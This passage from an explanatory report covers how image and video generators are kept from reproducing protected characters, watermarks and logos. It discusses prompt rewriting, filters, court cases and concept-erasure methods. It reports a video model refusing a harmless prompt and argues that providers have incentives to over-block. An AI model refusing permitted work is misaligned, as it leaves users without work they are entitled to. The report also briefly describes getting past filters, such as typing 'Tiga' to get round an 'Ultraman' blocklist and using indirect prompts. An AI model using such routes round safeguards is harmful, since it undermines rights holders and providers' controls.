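GPT-4 has to avoid the character while staying close to the user's request, and these goals conflict because the obvious way to stay close is to describe the character. The words that best describe Mario are also the most common in captions of Mario pictures. For each character, He and colleagues counted how many of the five strongest LAION keywords remained in the rewritten prompt. Rewrites that failed contained an average of 0.67 keywords, and successful ones 0.39. This is only a correlation, and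 both numbers are low, so other words must also matter. But similarity to the character's name showed the same pattern. The researchers generated 100 rewrites per character and ranked them by their similarity to the name, as measured by the text encoder. The most similar rewrites produced 20 characters, and the least similar 12.

A stray watermark is harder to prevent by rewriting the request, because the request contains no name to remove. One prompt that gave users a Getty banner was "photo of two girls hugging". Nothing in it suggests a watermark in the way that "plumber" suggests Mario, and even the experts in the Getty case found it hard to predict which requests would produce one. When He and colleagues gave VideoFusion keywords for characters, some of its videos also contained watermarks, which none of the keywords had asked for.

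Rewriting might still help if the new words happen to be less like stock-photo captions. It could equally do harm if the rewriter turns "two friends" into a detailed description of a smiling couple in a bright office, which closely resembles a stock-photo caption. In the Getty case, ChatGPT's rewordings of Getty captions still produced watermarks, but nobody had asked ChatGPT to avoid them.

A provider could copy the method that worked for characters by finding the watermarked pictures in its training data, counting which words are unusually common in their captions, and telling the rewriter to avoid those words. This might work for phrases such as "vector art". But once the provider has found the watermarked pictures, it can remove them before training the next model, which would also help with requests it didn't anticipate. Rewriting makes more sense as a stopgap for a model already in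 use.

Logos are somewhere in between. A language model has learned that laptops often have Apple logos, so it can add "plain lid" to the request without being told which brand to avoid. *CIDER*'s results suggest that positive descriptions like this work better than "no logo", at least when somebody chooses them well.

### Choosing the most ordinary picture

*Tackling Copyright Issues in AI Image Generation Through Originality Estimation and Genericization* (Chiba-Okabe and Su, 2024) builds on the idea that copyright protects distinctive work more strongly than ordinary work. Its method, PREGen, generates many images and returns the most ordinary one.

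A language model first rewrites the request to remove any character. It then writes 20 variations of the result, in four batches of five, and within each batch it sees its earlier variations so that it doesn't repeat itself. The image model makes one picture from each variation, with a negative prompt that contains the character's name and five keywords. For each picture yᵢ, the system calculates the average distance to the other 19:

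originality(yᵢ) = (1/19) · Σ d(yᵢ, yⱼ), summed over all j ≠ i

The system measures the distance d between the pictures' CLIP embeddings, and the user sees only the picture with the lowest score. If one of the 20 looks like Mario and the rest show assorted men with moustaches, the Mario picture is far from the others, so it scores higher and the user doesn't see it.

Chiba-Okabe and Su used the same 50 characters to compare PREGen with He and colleagues' combination of rewriting and a negative prompt. The table gives the number of characters detected, averaged over three runs.

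| Request | Method | Playground v2.5 | PixArt-α | SDXL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Character's name | No fix | 39.3 | 28.0 | 41.3 |
| Character's name | Rewriting and negative prompt | 6.7 | 2.7 | 1.3 |
| Character's name | PREGen | 3.3 | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| 50-word description | No fix | 13.3 | 13.7 | 13.3 |
| 50-word description | Rewriting and negative prompt | 1.3 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| 50-word description | PREGen | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |

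PREGen did at least as well as rewriting plus a negative prompt in every column, but that simpler combination had already removed most of the characters. On SDXL, generating 19 extra pictures per request removed one more character out of 50. With ten pictures per request, PREGen did about as well as the simpler combination or better, but it still needed a lot of computing for a small gain. Its pictures showed the right general kind of character about as often, though they seemed to match the details of the request less closely.

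Selecting the most typical picture, as PREGen does, would probably be a poor fix for marks. Suppose 5 of the 20 pictures have a watermark, two pictures of the same kind are 0.1 apart, and a marked and an unmarked picture are 0.3 apart. A marked picture is then 0.26 from the others on average and an unmarked one 0.15, so PREGen delivers an unmarked one. If 15 of the 20 have the watermark, the averages swap and PREGen picks a marked picture every time. Chiba-Okabe and Su warn of the same failure with characters, since the phrase "Italian plumber" is so strongly tied to Mario that the most typical picture may well be of him. The method would therefore make logos even more frequent in pictures of the products that most often have them. A small logo also barely changes the CLIP distance between two whole pictures, so the choice would mostly depend on other features.

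### Blending two prompts

In *Guardians of Generation*, Roy, Mishra and colleagues (2025) tried to keep more of the user's request. Their system compares the request with a list of protected concepts and uses a language model to check whether it breaks the rules. If either check flags the request, a language model rewrites it, and the system repeats the check until nothing protected remains.

The image model then receives a blend of both prompts. The text encoder turns the original into numbers φ(original) and the rewrite into φ(rewrite), and the system mixes them:

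φ(mix) = (1 − α) · φ(original) + α · φ(rewrite)

At α = 0 the image is based only on the original request, and at α = 1 only on the rewrite. Roy and colleagues mostly used values between 0.5 and 0.7, so the original prompt, including any protected name, still has some influence on the picture. A provider can set α according to how much risk it will accept to stay close to the request.

Roy and colleagues tested 33 concepts: 11 cartoon characters, 8 celebrities, 8 brand logos and 6 famous paintings. Depending on the guidance strength, the judge detected between 1 and 9 protected concepts on SDXL and between 3 and 7 on FLUX. They don't give the numbers without protection, so we can't say how many their system prevented. The main results also combine all four categories, so they don't show how well the system did on logos.

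The effect of α is clearer in a smaller test on FLUX, whose prompts described the 11 cartoon characters without naming them. Raising α from 0.65 to 0.70 reduced detections from 8 to 3, while consistency with the request rose from 0.71 to 0.74. At 0.75 there were 2 detections, but consistency fell to 0.67.

The system also increased the time per picture from 39 to 188 seconds on SDXL and from 57 to 251 seconds on FLUX. It rewrites only the requests it flags, so it would not change a request for a laptop or a pair of hugging girls unless somebody had put those on the protected list.

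### Adding a standing instruction

Adding the same text to every request takes much less work. Microsoft recommends that its customers do this with a system message. *Safer Prompts* (Reißinger, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested several wordings on Stable Diffusion 2, putting the instructions directly into the image model's prompt, around the caption, without using a language model to rewrite it.

They first generated pictures from 5,000 training captions and kept the 67 captions whose picture had a CLIP similarity above 0.85 to some training picture. They then made 75 pictures per caption with each wording, for a total of 5,025 pictures per wording.

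| Wording | Pictures above the similarity threshold |
|---|---|
| Caption only ("Generate an image of ...") | 41.4% |
| A list of things the image must not include | 34.9% |
| A request for an original picture without recognisable characters or logos | 20.4% |
| Four numbered steps, ending with a check of the result | 9.6% |

The list of prohibitions made no statistically significant difference to average similarity in a caption-by-caption comparison, which is consistent with how poorly "no logo" has worked. The longer instructions helped much more. Reißinger and colleagues call the last one "chain-of-thought prompting", after a technique that gets language models to reason in steps.

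Stable Diffusion 2, however, can't reason or check its work. Its text encoder only turns the prompt into numbers, and it reads at most 77 tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The four steps are longer than that, so the encoder probably never received the final check. A simpler explanation is that the steps dilute the prompt. A caption such as "Vincent Van Gogh Cafe Terrace At Night" reproduces the painting because it closely matches the training caption, and dozens of extra words about creativity and novelty weaken that match. The researchers could have tested this by adding the same amount of irrelevant text, but they didn't. The pictures made with the four steps also scored noticeably lower on an automatic measure of attractiveness.

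Dilution might work for a memorised picture that depends on one exact caption. It should work less well for a mark that the model associates with thousands of captions, because the mark doesn't depend on exact wording. The study doesn't show whether this is true, because it compared whole pictures and didn't count logos, even though one of its instructions told the model to avoid them.

### What rewriting gains and costs

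The best argument for rewriting requests is that it is easy to add. A service that already uses a language model can add a rule to its system prompt in minutes, whereas retraining an image model can take weeks or months. The rule applies to every new request, and the provider can remove it just as quickly if it causes problems.

Users also usually get at least roughly the picture they wanted, which is better than a refusal. In He and colleagues' test, CONS rose slightly after rewriting, from 0.75 to 0.80, probably because the new prompts were more detailed. But any video-game plumber counts as a success under CONS, even if the user wanted Mario for a school essay about Nintendo.

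When OpenAI tested ways to apply DALL-E 3's rules about how to depict people, improving the system prompt helped less than adding a second language model. The system scored 60.8 with the original system prompt and 64.0 with a better one, on a scale that is only meaningful for comparisons. Adding a second model to revise the prompt again raised the score to as much as 77.1. OpenAI launched with only the better system prompt because a second model would have made the service slower and more complicated. PREGen and Guardians of Generation add far longer delays than the second model would have.

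A rewriter can also change things unrelated to the rule. OpenAI wanted more variety in pictures of people, so it had GPT-4 add details such as ethnicity when a request left them out. When one request described tiny potato kings in a palace made of potatoes, GPT-4 added a middle-aged Filipino man and a young white woman to the crowd. In another example, adding the word "Japanese" to a description of an old man reading in a park changed the park as well as the man.

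Rules about protected content can have the same problem. Roy and colleagues imagine a policy that forbids pearl earrings, presumably because of Vermeer's painting, and a rewriter that replaces them with "a unique ornament". The result would be useless to a jeweller who wanted a picture of pearl earrings.

Such changes are harder to work around when users can't see the rules. Someone who asks for a Picasso-inspired cat and receives a cat "with abstract features and bright, bold colors" may conclude that the model is bad at Picasso. The system prompt that He and colleagues adapted contains the line "Do not discuss copyright policies in responses", but they edited parts of the prompt, so OpenAI may not have written that line. A refusal is more annoying, but the user at least learns that a rule exists. A provider could get most of the benefit of both approaches by delivering the rewritten version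 with a short note about what it changed and why. The jeweller could then object, and the provider would learn that its rule about earrings was too broad.

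## Film characters: filters added under legal pressure

Public tests of services' filters have involved film and cartoon characters far more than any other memorised content. Studios pay lawyers to look for failures, and since 2024 courts have had to consider how good a filter needs to be. Models learn characters in much the same way as marks, and He and colleagues found that models can draw characters the prompt doesn't name.

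The main difference from watermarks is that people usually want the character. Someone who types "Darth Vader" and gets a refusal may well reword the prompt, whereas hardly anyone would make an effort to get a watermark back. But people who want a character tend to name it, so a prompt blocklist can catch the request.

### The Ultraman ruling

Ultraman is the hero of a Japanese television franchise that began in 1966 and is very popular in China. In late December 2023, the Shanghai company that holds the exclusive Chinese licence found that an image website generated pictures of him on request. It sued, and on 8 February 2024 the Guangzhou Internet Court (2024) held the website's operator liable for copyright infringement. This may have been the first ruling anywhere to hold the operator of a generative AI service directly liable.

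The court kept the operator anonymous and called the website "Tab". The operator passed users' requests to another company's image model and hadn't trained one itself. When the court papers arrived, the operator started blocking "Ultraman" and any keyword containing that word. But users could still get pictures of him by typing "Tiga", the name of a character in the series, according to Wolters Kluwer's *“Awaken, the warrior of light” What lessons can we learn from Ultraman?* The court ruled just under a month after the filing, so the operator had only a few weeks to find such gaps.

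The court decided that this blocklist wasn't enough. It ordered the operator to take technical measures to stop users from generating infringing pictures, but it didn't prescribe a list of keywords. According to HFG's *Ultraman defeats AI generated copies*, the court's standard was that users must be able to use prompts related to Ultraman normally, but the pictures they get must not be substantially similar to the Ultraman works in the case.

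Tab's blocklist refused everyone who typed "Ultraman", including any parent who only wanted the name on a birthday banner, but failed to stop people from generating the hero by typing "Tiga". The operator could have added "Tiga" to the list, but it would then have refused more people, and no list of names can catch a prompt that just describes a giant silver-and-red alien.

To meet the standard, a provider has to control what its pictures show. It could compare finished pictures with the Ultraman works and withhold close matches, or rewrite requests so that the model draws a different hero. According to King & Wood Mallesons' *China's First Case on AIGC Output Infringement*, the service should no longer produce any substantially similar picture, whichever Ultraman-related prompt a user enters. This is difficult, since even rewriting combined with a negative prompt didn't stop every character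 in He and colleagues' test.

The court doesn't seem to have expected perfection, however. It thought it unwise to overburden providers while the industry was young, and asked for "reasonable and affordable precautions". The blocklist didn't protect the operator from liability, but it probably reduced the damages. The court awarded 10,000 yuan (about €1,270) of the 300,000 the licensee had requested, partly because the operator had tried to block the pictures. It also faulted the operator for having no complaints procedure, no warning to users about other people's rights and no labels on its AI-made pictures. Fixing these would help rights holders find and report copies, but it wouldn't change what the model draws.

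The licensee had also asked the court to make the operator delete Ultraman from the training data. The court refused because the operator hadn't trained the model. Chinese rules on generative AI list further training among the ways to correct illegal content, but the company that could have done this wasn't the defendant. Ultraman therefore stayed in the model, and any other website using the model would have needed its own filter.

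In a separate case about Ultraman pictures on another AI platform, the Hangzhou Internet Court refused to order the removal of all Ultraman material because some uses of it are lawful, Mondaq reports. China's Supreme People's Court has since cited an Ultraman case as an example of balance. It said a provider's duty of care should be reasonable and match its ability to manage information, according to Huanqiu's *最高法详解“奥特曼”图侵权案 正起草文件规范AI生成物独创性认定*. On that view, a small website that rents a model would have a lighter duty than the company that trained it.

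### The studios' argument against Midjourney

Unlike Tab's operator, Midjourney both trains its models and runs the service people use to access them, so it could apply every fix discussed so far. Disney and Universal sued Midjourney in a California federal court on 11 June 2025. Warner Bros. sued in September, and the court has since combined the cases.

Disney and Universal's *Complaint for Direct Copyright Infringement and Secondary Copyright Infringement* (2025) calls Midjourney a "virtual vending machine" for copies of their characters and shows pictures of Darth Vader and the Minions that the service made from simple prompts. The studios also allege that the prompt "superhero fight scene" produced a picture that included Spider-Man, although it didn't name him. This is similar to a stray logo on a generated picture of a laptop, because in both cases the user asks for something generic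 and gets a company's intellectual property.

Much of the studios' complaint against Midjourney is about filters that already exist. Midjourney blocks nudity, violence, hate speech and disrespectful pictures of public figures. According to Sterne Kessler, users whose prompts break these rules get a standard rejection from an "AI Moderator". The company's terms also say it can block some text automatically. The studios argue that Midjourney could use the same kinds of measure for their characters, by rejecting prompts that ask for them and screening finished pictures. They add that competitors already do this, and that Midjourney ignored their requests to do the same before they sued.

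This argument is convincing for prompts that name a character. A company that can refuse a list of obscene words can also refuse "Darth Vader", and Midjourney could have started with the list of films and characters the studios attached to their complaint. The argument is less convincing for screening images, because a character detector has to recognise thousands of characters in any pose or art style, while a nudity detector looks for one kind of thing. But characters usually fill a good part of the picture, so a similarity search has a better chance of finding Shrek than a small logo on a laptop lid.

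Neither measure would reliably deal with "superhero fight scene". The prompt contains nothing to reject, and blocking the word "superhero" would also turn away users who have invented their own. Unless Midjourney changed the model, only a check of the finished picture could catch Spider-Man. The studios argue that Midjourney could have left their works out of its training data, but the injunction they seek is mainly about the service. It would stop Midjourney from offering image generation "without appropriate copyright protection measures". The studios don't specify in their request how well those measures would have to work.

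The studios also say that Midjourney is liable for what its users do, even if it argues that the users make the pictures. A company can be liable for its users' infringement if it had the right and ability to control the infringement and profited from it. As evidence of control, the studios cite Midjourney's existing nudity and violence filters, its choice of training data and its power to block users. As evidence of profit, they cite its revenue of $300 million in 2024. If this argument succeeds, a provider that filters one kind of content will find it harder to claim that it couldn't filter another. That might slightly discourage filtering in general, though hardly any commercial service could do without a filter for sexual and violent pictures.

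### Midjourney's reply

In its answer to the complaint on 6 August 2025, Midjourney (2025) admitted that it limits violence and nudity, but denied that characters are comparable. It argued that it can't know whether a picture infringes copyright unless the owner notifies it and it learns how somebody is using the picture. People may have lawful reasons to draw a famous character, such as non-commercial fan art, trying out ideas, or social criticism. The company said the studios should have used its takedown procedure, in which an owner lists the web addresses of particular pictures and Midjourney's users get a chance to respond. *Disney's Output Focus Puts Fresh Spin on AI Copyright Litigation* (Bloomberg Government, 2025) reports the company's claim that it can't police all of its tens of millions of users and has to rely on such notices.

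Midjourney is right that a picture of Darth Vader, like one of the Nike swoosh, doesn't reveal how somebody will use it. The law is also unsettled on which characters copyright protects. Courts have protected Rocky, Godzilla and James Bond, but in 2025 a US appeals court refused protection to "Eleanor", the Ford Mustang in *Gone in 60 Seconds*, as Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) notes. Even a filter that recognised Eleanor perfectly would have blocked a car that character copyright doesn't stop anybody from drawing.

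But the same reasoning would rule out filters that Midjourney already uses. Most pictures of nudity are lawful, and many are art, yet the company blocks them without checking each user's intent. It evidently accepts some over-blocking to keep certain content off its service. The question is whether characters also justify over-blocking, and Midjourney has a commercial reason to say no, since characters attract subscribers.

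Takedown notices also suit hosting websites better than image generators. A video site can remove a pirated copy of a film, but if Midjourney removes a picture of Elsa, another user can generate a new one in seconds. The studios cite reports that Midjourney had nearly 21 million subscribers in September 2024. If one in a hundred of them made one Disney picture each month, Disney would have to send about 210,000 notices a month to report them all. Midjourney displays many users' pictures on a public page called Explore, but Disney can't report pictures that users never publish.

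Notices would work even worse for stray marks. Users mostly throw marked pictures away, so a stock-photo agency never sees them and has no web addresses to report. The agency could usefully tell the provider that a certain kind of prompt produces its banner, but a procedure that requires web addresses isn't designed for that.

### Where the case stood in December 2026

As of early December 2026, no court appears to have ruled on whether Midjourney must filter characters. The two sides have spent much of the year arguing about evidence and which claims should go ahead.

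In March 2026 the US Supreme Court limited the liability of internet service providers for their customers' copyright infringement. Midjourney then asked the court hearing the studios' case to narrow it. The studios replied that the ruling still allows claims against companies that intentionally promote infringement, according to Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case*. If Midjourney wins this argument, its existing filters may matter less, because they are evidence for the studios' fallback claim about users. The studios would still have their main claim that Midjourney itself makes the copies.

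Midjourney also wants to know how the studios use AI. Law360's *Midjourney Faces Discovery Limits Into Studios' AI Use* reported that in June a magistrate judge ordered the studios to hand over some of this information but rejected the company's broader requests. Midjourney objected in July (Grant, 2026, *Midjourney strikes back*). It suspects that the studios themselves train models on unlicensed work, which would support its claim that everyone in the industry does so. David Singer, the studios' lead lawyer, called the request a fishing expedition. He also said that the studios don't want to shut the company down, only to stop it from copying their films and shows (Сизов, 2026, *Midjourney*).

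On 29 September, the magistrate judge approved a plan that both sides had agreed. Midjourney must copy all the pictures and videos it used to train versions 4 to 8 into cloud storage that the studios' lawyers control, according to PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge approves a protocol under which Midjourney must copy all image* (2026). Midjourney has disclosed very little about this data, and Stanford CRFM's *Midjourney Transparency Report* gives it a score of zero for disclosing how it acquires data.

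With the data, and the captions if Midjourney hands those over too, the studios' experts could count the pictures of Spider-Man and find which words tend to accompany them. They could then test whether prompts that use those words but leave out his name still produce him, as He et al. did with captions from LAION. The data would presumably also show how many pictures have watermarks or visible logos, but neither side has a reason to look for those.

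### ByteDance, OpenAI and Google

ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, changed course much faster than Midjourney. It launched its video model Seedance 2.0 in February 2026, and users immediately shared clips of Spider-Man, Darth Vader and SpongeBob SquarePants. Disney and Paramount sent letters demanding that ByteDance stop. The Decoder reported that Disney complained ByteDance was treating its characters like free clip art, and that Singer, who also represents Disney here, called it a "virtual smash-and-grab". The Japanese government opened an investigation, according to the OECD's *Seedance 2.0 AI Video Generator Causes Copyright Infringement Concerns and Investigation* (2026).

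Within days ByteDance promised to strengthen its safeguards against iconic characters and fake celebrities, as Ars Technica's *ByteDance backpedals after Seedance 2.0 turned Hollywood icons into AI “clip art”* (2026) reported. On 17 August it signed an agreement with the Motion Picture Association, which represents the big studios. The agreement also covers Seedream, ByteDance's image model. ByteDance says its newer models have stronger protection, and both sides promise to keep improving it, according to ETtoday's *生成電影角色引發版權疑慮 字節跳動與好萊塢現達成AI著作權協議* (2026). The ETtoday article doesn't describe the protection or give a target for how often it must work.

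When OpenAI launched the Sora 2 video app in autumn 2025, copyright owners had to ask if they wanted their characters kept out. Within days, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised owners more detailed control, closer to a system in which they give permission first. No Film School's *Is This Hollywood's New Weapon Against AI?* mentions Disney's later billion-dollar deal with OpenAI, which allowed Sora users to make videos of Disney characters.

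Filters make a deal like that more convenient for both the provider and the studio. The provider can unblock Elsa on the day Disney signs, and block her again if the deal ends, by editing a list. If it had removed her from the training data, it would have to retrain the model to add her back. Filters have no such advantage for stray marks. It's hard to imagine a customer paying for a Getty banner to appear at random, so a provider loses nothing by removing that association from the model for good.

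Disney sent a similar letter to Google in December 2025. In an outside audit in October 2026, Google's image model, Nano Banana, still produced at least one protected character from a prompt that didn't name it.

### Harmless requests that services refuse

When a company tightens a filter quickly, it is likely to refuse harmless requests more often. For example, in *AI video supertest*, dantaylorwatt gave several video models the same difficult prompt, in which an elderly woman holds a teacup in a small room full of toy ducks and Christmas crackers, then appears in scrubs to remove somebody's appendix. Seedance 2.0 refused, with a message that the content might involve copyrighted characters, brands or real people, among other things.

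The prompt doesn't mention a character or a brand. The filter may have reacted to the toy ducks, to the initials engraved on the woman's ring, or to the surgery, which has nothing to do with copyright. A message that lists so many possible reasons doesn't help the user work out what to change. The example is also weak evidence about copyright filters, because we don't know which reason applied. Nor can we tell whether Seedance would have accepted the prompt before the studios complained.

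Anecdotes like this are nearly all the evidence we have, because few people with money or authority count wrongful refusals. Studios and the companies that hope to sell to them look for characters that the filters miss, while the user with the teacup moves on to another model. A provider that has just received a letter from Disney therefore knows roughly how much failing to block Darth Vader could cost (up to $150,000 per work in a US court if the infringement is wilful), but has no comparable figure for refusing an innocent request. This makes it commercially sensible to set the filter too strictly.

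As with marks, a filter may block more good pictures than bad ones when few requests would produce a protected character. A provider could easily measure this by running a few thousand ordinary prompts through its service before and after each change, and could publish the number refused. The Guangzhou standard practically requires such a test, since a provider can't otherwise show that users can use related prompts normally.

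### VN.ai's audit of 15 models

In October 2026 VN.ai, a startup that checks generative AI for copyright problems, released its first quarterly report. It covered 15 popular models, including some that make video. Фильм Про's *Midjourney возглавила антирейтинг нейросетей по нарушению авторских прав голливудских студий* gives the main results and links to coverage of the report in the film industry magazine Deadline.

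In VN.ai's tests, Midjourney v8.1 produced studio-owned characters more often than its competitors. VN.ai also assessed what it calls brand safety, meaning whether a model puts famous characters in harmful situations such as violence or drug use. Midjourney did so on 37% of text prompts. MiniMax H3, a Chinese video model, did so 55% of the time when it started from an existing picture.

The 37% figure depends on what VN.ai typed, so it doesn't measure how many of all Midjourney pictures contain a character, or how many character pictures are harmful in everyday use. If the prompts asked for Mickey Mouse with a gun, 37% is the rate at which Midjourney's filters failed to stop an explicit request. If they asked for Mickey Mouse at a party and he turned up with a gun anyway, the result would be much more alarming. Фильм Про's account gives neither the prompts nor the scoring rules, so readers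 can't tell which is closer to the truth.

The precision of the figure also depends on the number of prompts. With 100 prompts, chance alone could easily move it by nine or ten percentage points in either direction, and with 1,000 by about three. The comparison with MiniMax H3 is even weaker, because that model was given a starting picture. If the picture already showed the character, the model only had to put the character in a bad situation, whereas Midjourney also had to draw the character.

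All 15 models produced a protected character at least once when the prompt didn't name it. This fits He and colleagues' results and means that no provider in the test had completely solved the problem of indirect prompts. But with enough attempts, even a rare failure is likely to appear. If a model produces a protected character on 1% of indirect prompts, a tester who tries 500 of them has a more than 99% chance of getting at least one. A model with an excellent filter and one with no filter could both fail this test, so a failure rate for each model would be much more informative.

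The audit also found that Seedance 2.5 did noticeably better after the studios' legal demands. This is probably the best evidence so far that such demands can change what a service delivers, and it is consistent with what ByteDance has said about its newer versions. ByteDance may have added filters, changed the training data or done both between versions 2.0 and 2.5, and the audit doesn't show which of these worked. It also doesn't show how many harmless requests the new version refuses, which matters because a model can always improve its score on such a test by refusing more.

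VN.ai sells this kind of testing, so it benefits when the results look bad. The results may still be right, and Midjourney's position at the bottom is plausible for a company that is in court defending its choice not to block characters. But a tester with no product to sell should repeat the test with published prompts, and include ordinary requests to measure over-blocking. More reports like this are likely, because another company, LightBar, is trying to build a similar business by having researchers look for prompts that get past the filters.

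Nelson Chu, VN.ai's founder, thinks developers allow famous characters because they are good marketing. In *Seedance 2.0 and the New AI Hollywood Playbook*, marsmag makes the same argument about Seedance, whose launch got enormous free publicity from the kind of clips ByteDance then promised to prevent. If they are right, Midjourney's filters are weak more because it doesn't want to block characters than because it can't. A provider's record on characters may then be a poor guide to how it would handle watermarks, which put customers off.

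### What officials expect of safeguards

In July 2025, the European Commission published a voluntary code of practice to help developers of general-purpose AI comply with the EU's AI Act. Its copyright chapter commits signatories to "appropriate and proportionate" technical safeguards to prevent their models from reproducing protected training content in an infringing way. They must also forbid infringing uses in their terms or, if the model is open, warn users in the documentation. Signatories must also give copyright owners a complaints contact, which the Guangzhou court had faulted Tab's operator for lacking.

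These commitments apply whether the developer runs the model in its own service or supplies it to somebody else. That would help in a case like Tab's, where the website had a poor filter and the company with access to the weights wasn't in court. But the code lets the developer choose the safeguard and sets no maximum error rate. For an open model, a warning in the documentation won't stop somebody who downloads the weights and ignores it.

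In May 2025, the US Copyright Office released a pre-publication version of the third part of its report on copyright and AI. It examines whether developers may train on copyrighted work without permission under fair use, the US doctrine that allows some unlicensed copying. The third of the four factors courts weigh is how much of the work was used. Training normally uses whole works, which counts against the developer. The Office says this may count less heavily if there are effective limits on the model's ability to output protected material from its training data. The safeguards it discusses include blocked prompts and system prompts that tell a model not to produce copyrighted characters.

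A filter could therefore help justify the training as well as reduce the number of infringing pictures, even though it doesn't change what the model has learned. The Office's view doesn't bind the courts, and much depends on what counts as "effective". Tab's blocklist presumably wouldn't, since one other name was enough to get around it. Still, Midjourney's main defence of its training is fair use, and the company may have weakened that defence by choosing not to block characters.

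Both documents are about copyright, so they are of limited use for marks. Getty's successful claim over its watermarks rested on trade mark law, and a short brand name in plain lettering often has no copyright protection. A provider could follow the European code carefully, block every character on the studios' list, and still deliver images of laptops with brand logos on their lids.

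## Removing the association from the model itself

Blocklists, rewriting and output filters all leave the model's weights unchanged. Concept erasure edits the weights so that, if it works, the model no longer produces the mark. That would help most in cases like the experiment by Jang and colleagues, in which the model kept drawing a toy that no caption or prompt had mentioned. A prompt filter would have no word to block, and an output filter that recognised the toy would reject every picture, however often the service tried again.

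The experiment also suggests why erasure is difficult. Most erasure methods start from the name of the thing to remove, and these captions never named the toy.

### Erased Stable Diffusion

Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, introduced Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), which *A Comprehensive Survey on Visual Concept Mining in Text-to-image Diffusion Models* (2025) describes as the first concept erasure method for text-to-image diffusion models. It needs no pictures, only a name such as "Nike". It uses two copies of the model, one frozen and one in training, and repeats four steps:

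1. The copy in training starts to generate a picture from the prompt "Nike" and stops while the picture is still noisy.
2. The frozen copy estimates the noise in that picture twice, once with the prompt "Nike" and once with an empty prompt ∅.
3. The training program combines the two estimates into a target: ε(∅) − η · (ε(Nike) − ε(∅)).
4. It adjusts the copy in training so that its own estimate for "Nike" moves closer to the target.

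This is the guidance formula with the plus sign changed to a minus, and η sets how strongly training pushes the model away from the word "Nike". ESD therefore builds something like a negative prompt into the weights, where users can't leave it out. Training takes 1,000 steps with one picture each. Retraining Stable Diffusion on data without explicit images, for version 2.0, took 150,000 GPU-hours. Version 2.0 still produced 417 pictures with exposed body parts on a standard set of 4,703 prompts, compared with 796 for version 1.4.

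ESD comes in two versions. ESD-x changes only the layers through which the prompt influences the picture, so its effect depends on the prompt naming the concept. ESD-u changes the other layers and can suppress a concept the prompt doesn't mention, which is necessary for removing a stray logo. But it is less precise. When Gandikota and colleagues used it to erase Van Gogh's style, it also removed aspects of that style from other artists' work.

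### Unified Concept Editing

Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, did without the training. Their method, UCE, calculates new weights directly in less than a minute. The layers it edits multiply the numbers that represent each word, c, by a matrix W. For every concept to erase, the developer picks a replacement c*, such as "shoe" for "Nike", and lists other concepts to preserve. UCE then finds the W that minimises

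Σ ‖W·c − W_old·c*‖² (over the concepts to erase) + Σ ‖W·c − W_old·c‖² (over the concepts to preserve)

The first sum makes the model treat "Nike" like "shoe", and the second keeps the listed concepts unchanged. An exact formula gives the solution. UCE could erase 100 artists at once with little loss of image quality, but at 500 quality collapsed. A standard measure of distance from real photographs rose from 14.5 to 72.4 (lower is better).

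UCE builds on an earlier method, TIME, which may suit stray logos better. TIME changes a model's defaults for details the prompt leaves open, for example by mapping "a pack of roses" to "a pack of blue roses". A developer could try mapping "laptop" to "laptop with a plain lid", which would make *CIDER*'s kind of substitution permanent without naming Apple. The UCE paper tested artists, objects and professions, not logos, so this is only a possibility. The developer would also have to identify every product that the model tends to draw with a logo.

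### Watermarks without a name

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2023) found in *Implicit Concept Removal of Diffusion Models* that erasing a concept by its name hardly works for watermarks. In 1,000 pictures from Stable Diffusion, they found practically no correlation between the word "watermark" in the prompt and a watermark in the picture (r = −0.08). So when ESD subtracts what the word contributes, it subtracts something other than a watermark.

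They then compared several fixes, using captions from web pictures as prompts.

| Fix | Pictures with a watermark |
|---|---|
| None | 11.13% |
| Negative prompt | 11.13% |
| ESD | 11.28% |
| Safe Latent Diffusion, a more elaborate form of negative guidance | 9.92% |
| Geom-Erasing, the researchers' own method | 7.31% |

The second row gives the count that users' posts in the Getty case lacked, and it shows that the negative prompt made no difference. The starting rate of 11% is far above Stability's result of no watermarks in 4,000 pictures. But web captions resemble stock-photo captions more than users' prompts do, and Liu and colleagues counted any watermark, not just Getty's.

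Geom-Erasing, the most effective method in the table, provides a better negative prompt rather than erasing the association. A detector finds the watermarks in a set of pictures, and the program adds the word "watermark" to those captions, along with special tokens that record where each mark is. Training links these tokens to the marks, and they then work as a negative prompt. Stability's "watermark conditioning" may have been similar. To fix the existing model, Liu and colleagues trained only the new tokens, so the association stays in the weights and the watermarks come back if somebody leaves out the negative prompt.

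Geom-Erasing worked better when applied during training. When the researchers trained Stable Diffusion further on photographs, half of them watermarked, 30.4% of the pictures it generated had watermarks. With Geom-Erasing, 5.0% did, slightly fewer than the 7.1% after training on photographs without watermarks. This suggests that a developer who can't remove every marked picture could label the marks instead. That still requires a detector, but the method worked even when the marks' locations were fairly imprecise.

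### Keeping the shoe without the swoosh

*From Unlearning to UNBRANDING* argues that ordinary erasure has the wrong goal for brands. In its definition, erasing a concept means changing the probability of each picture x for a given prompt:

- If x shows the concept, its new probability is close to zero.
- If it doesn't, its probability stays as it was.

This leaves a gap when nearly every picture for a prompt shows the concept. If a model puts a swoosh on almost all its running shoes, ruling those pictures out leaves it with hardly anything to draw. Unbranding instead pairs each branded picture x with a counterpart ψ(x), the most similar picture in which a detector finds no brand. The model should deliver ψ(x) where it would have delivered x, so the user still gets the shoe. (The paper's equation, read literally, gives the counterpart's old probability to the branded picture, but the text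 makes the aim clear.)

The researchers tested existing erasure methods against this goal. They measured brand presence B, the share of pictures in which the brand is still recognisable, and fidelity S, how closely each picture matches the original model's version in object, shape and layout, ignoring logos. A vision-language model scored fidelity, and pictures that differed too much from the original automatically scored zero. The table shows some of the results.

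| Model | Method | Brand presence | Fidelity | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | SDD | 1.08% | 2.63% | 50.78% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | ESD-x | 23.65% | 43.46% | 59.91% |
| SDXL | ESD-u | 0.00% | 0.00% | 50.00% |
| SDXL | UCE | 31.95% | 65.85% | 66.95% |
| FLUX.1-dev | ESD-x | 18.19% | 13.73% | 47.77% |
| FLUX.1-dev | EraseAnything | 57.70% | 71.18% | 56.74% |

SDD removes the logo along with everything else the user asked for, probably because it trains the model to respond to the brand's name as if the prompt were empty.

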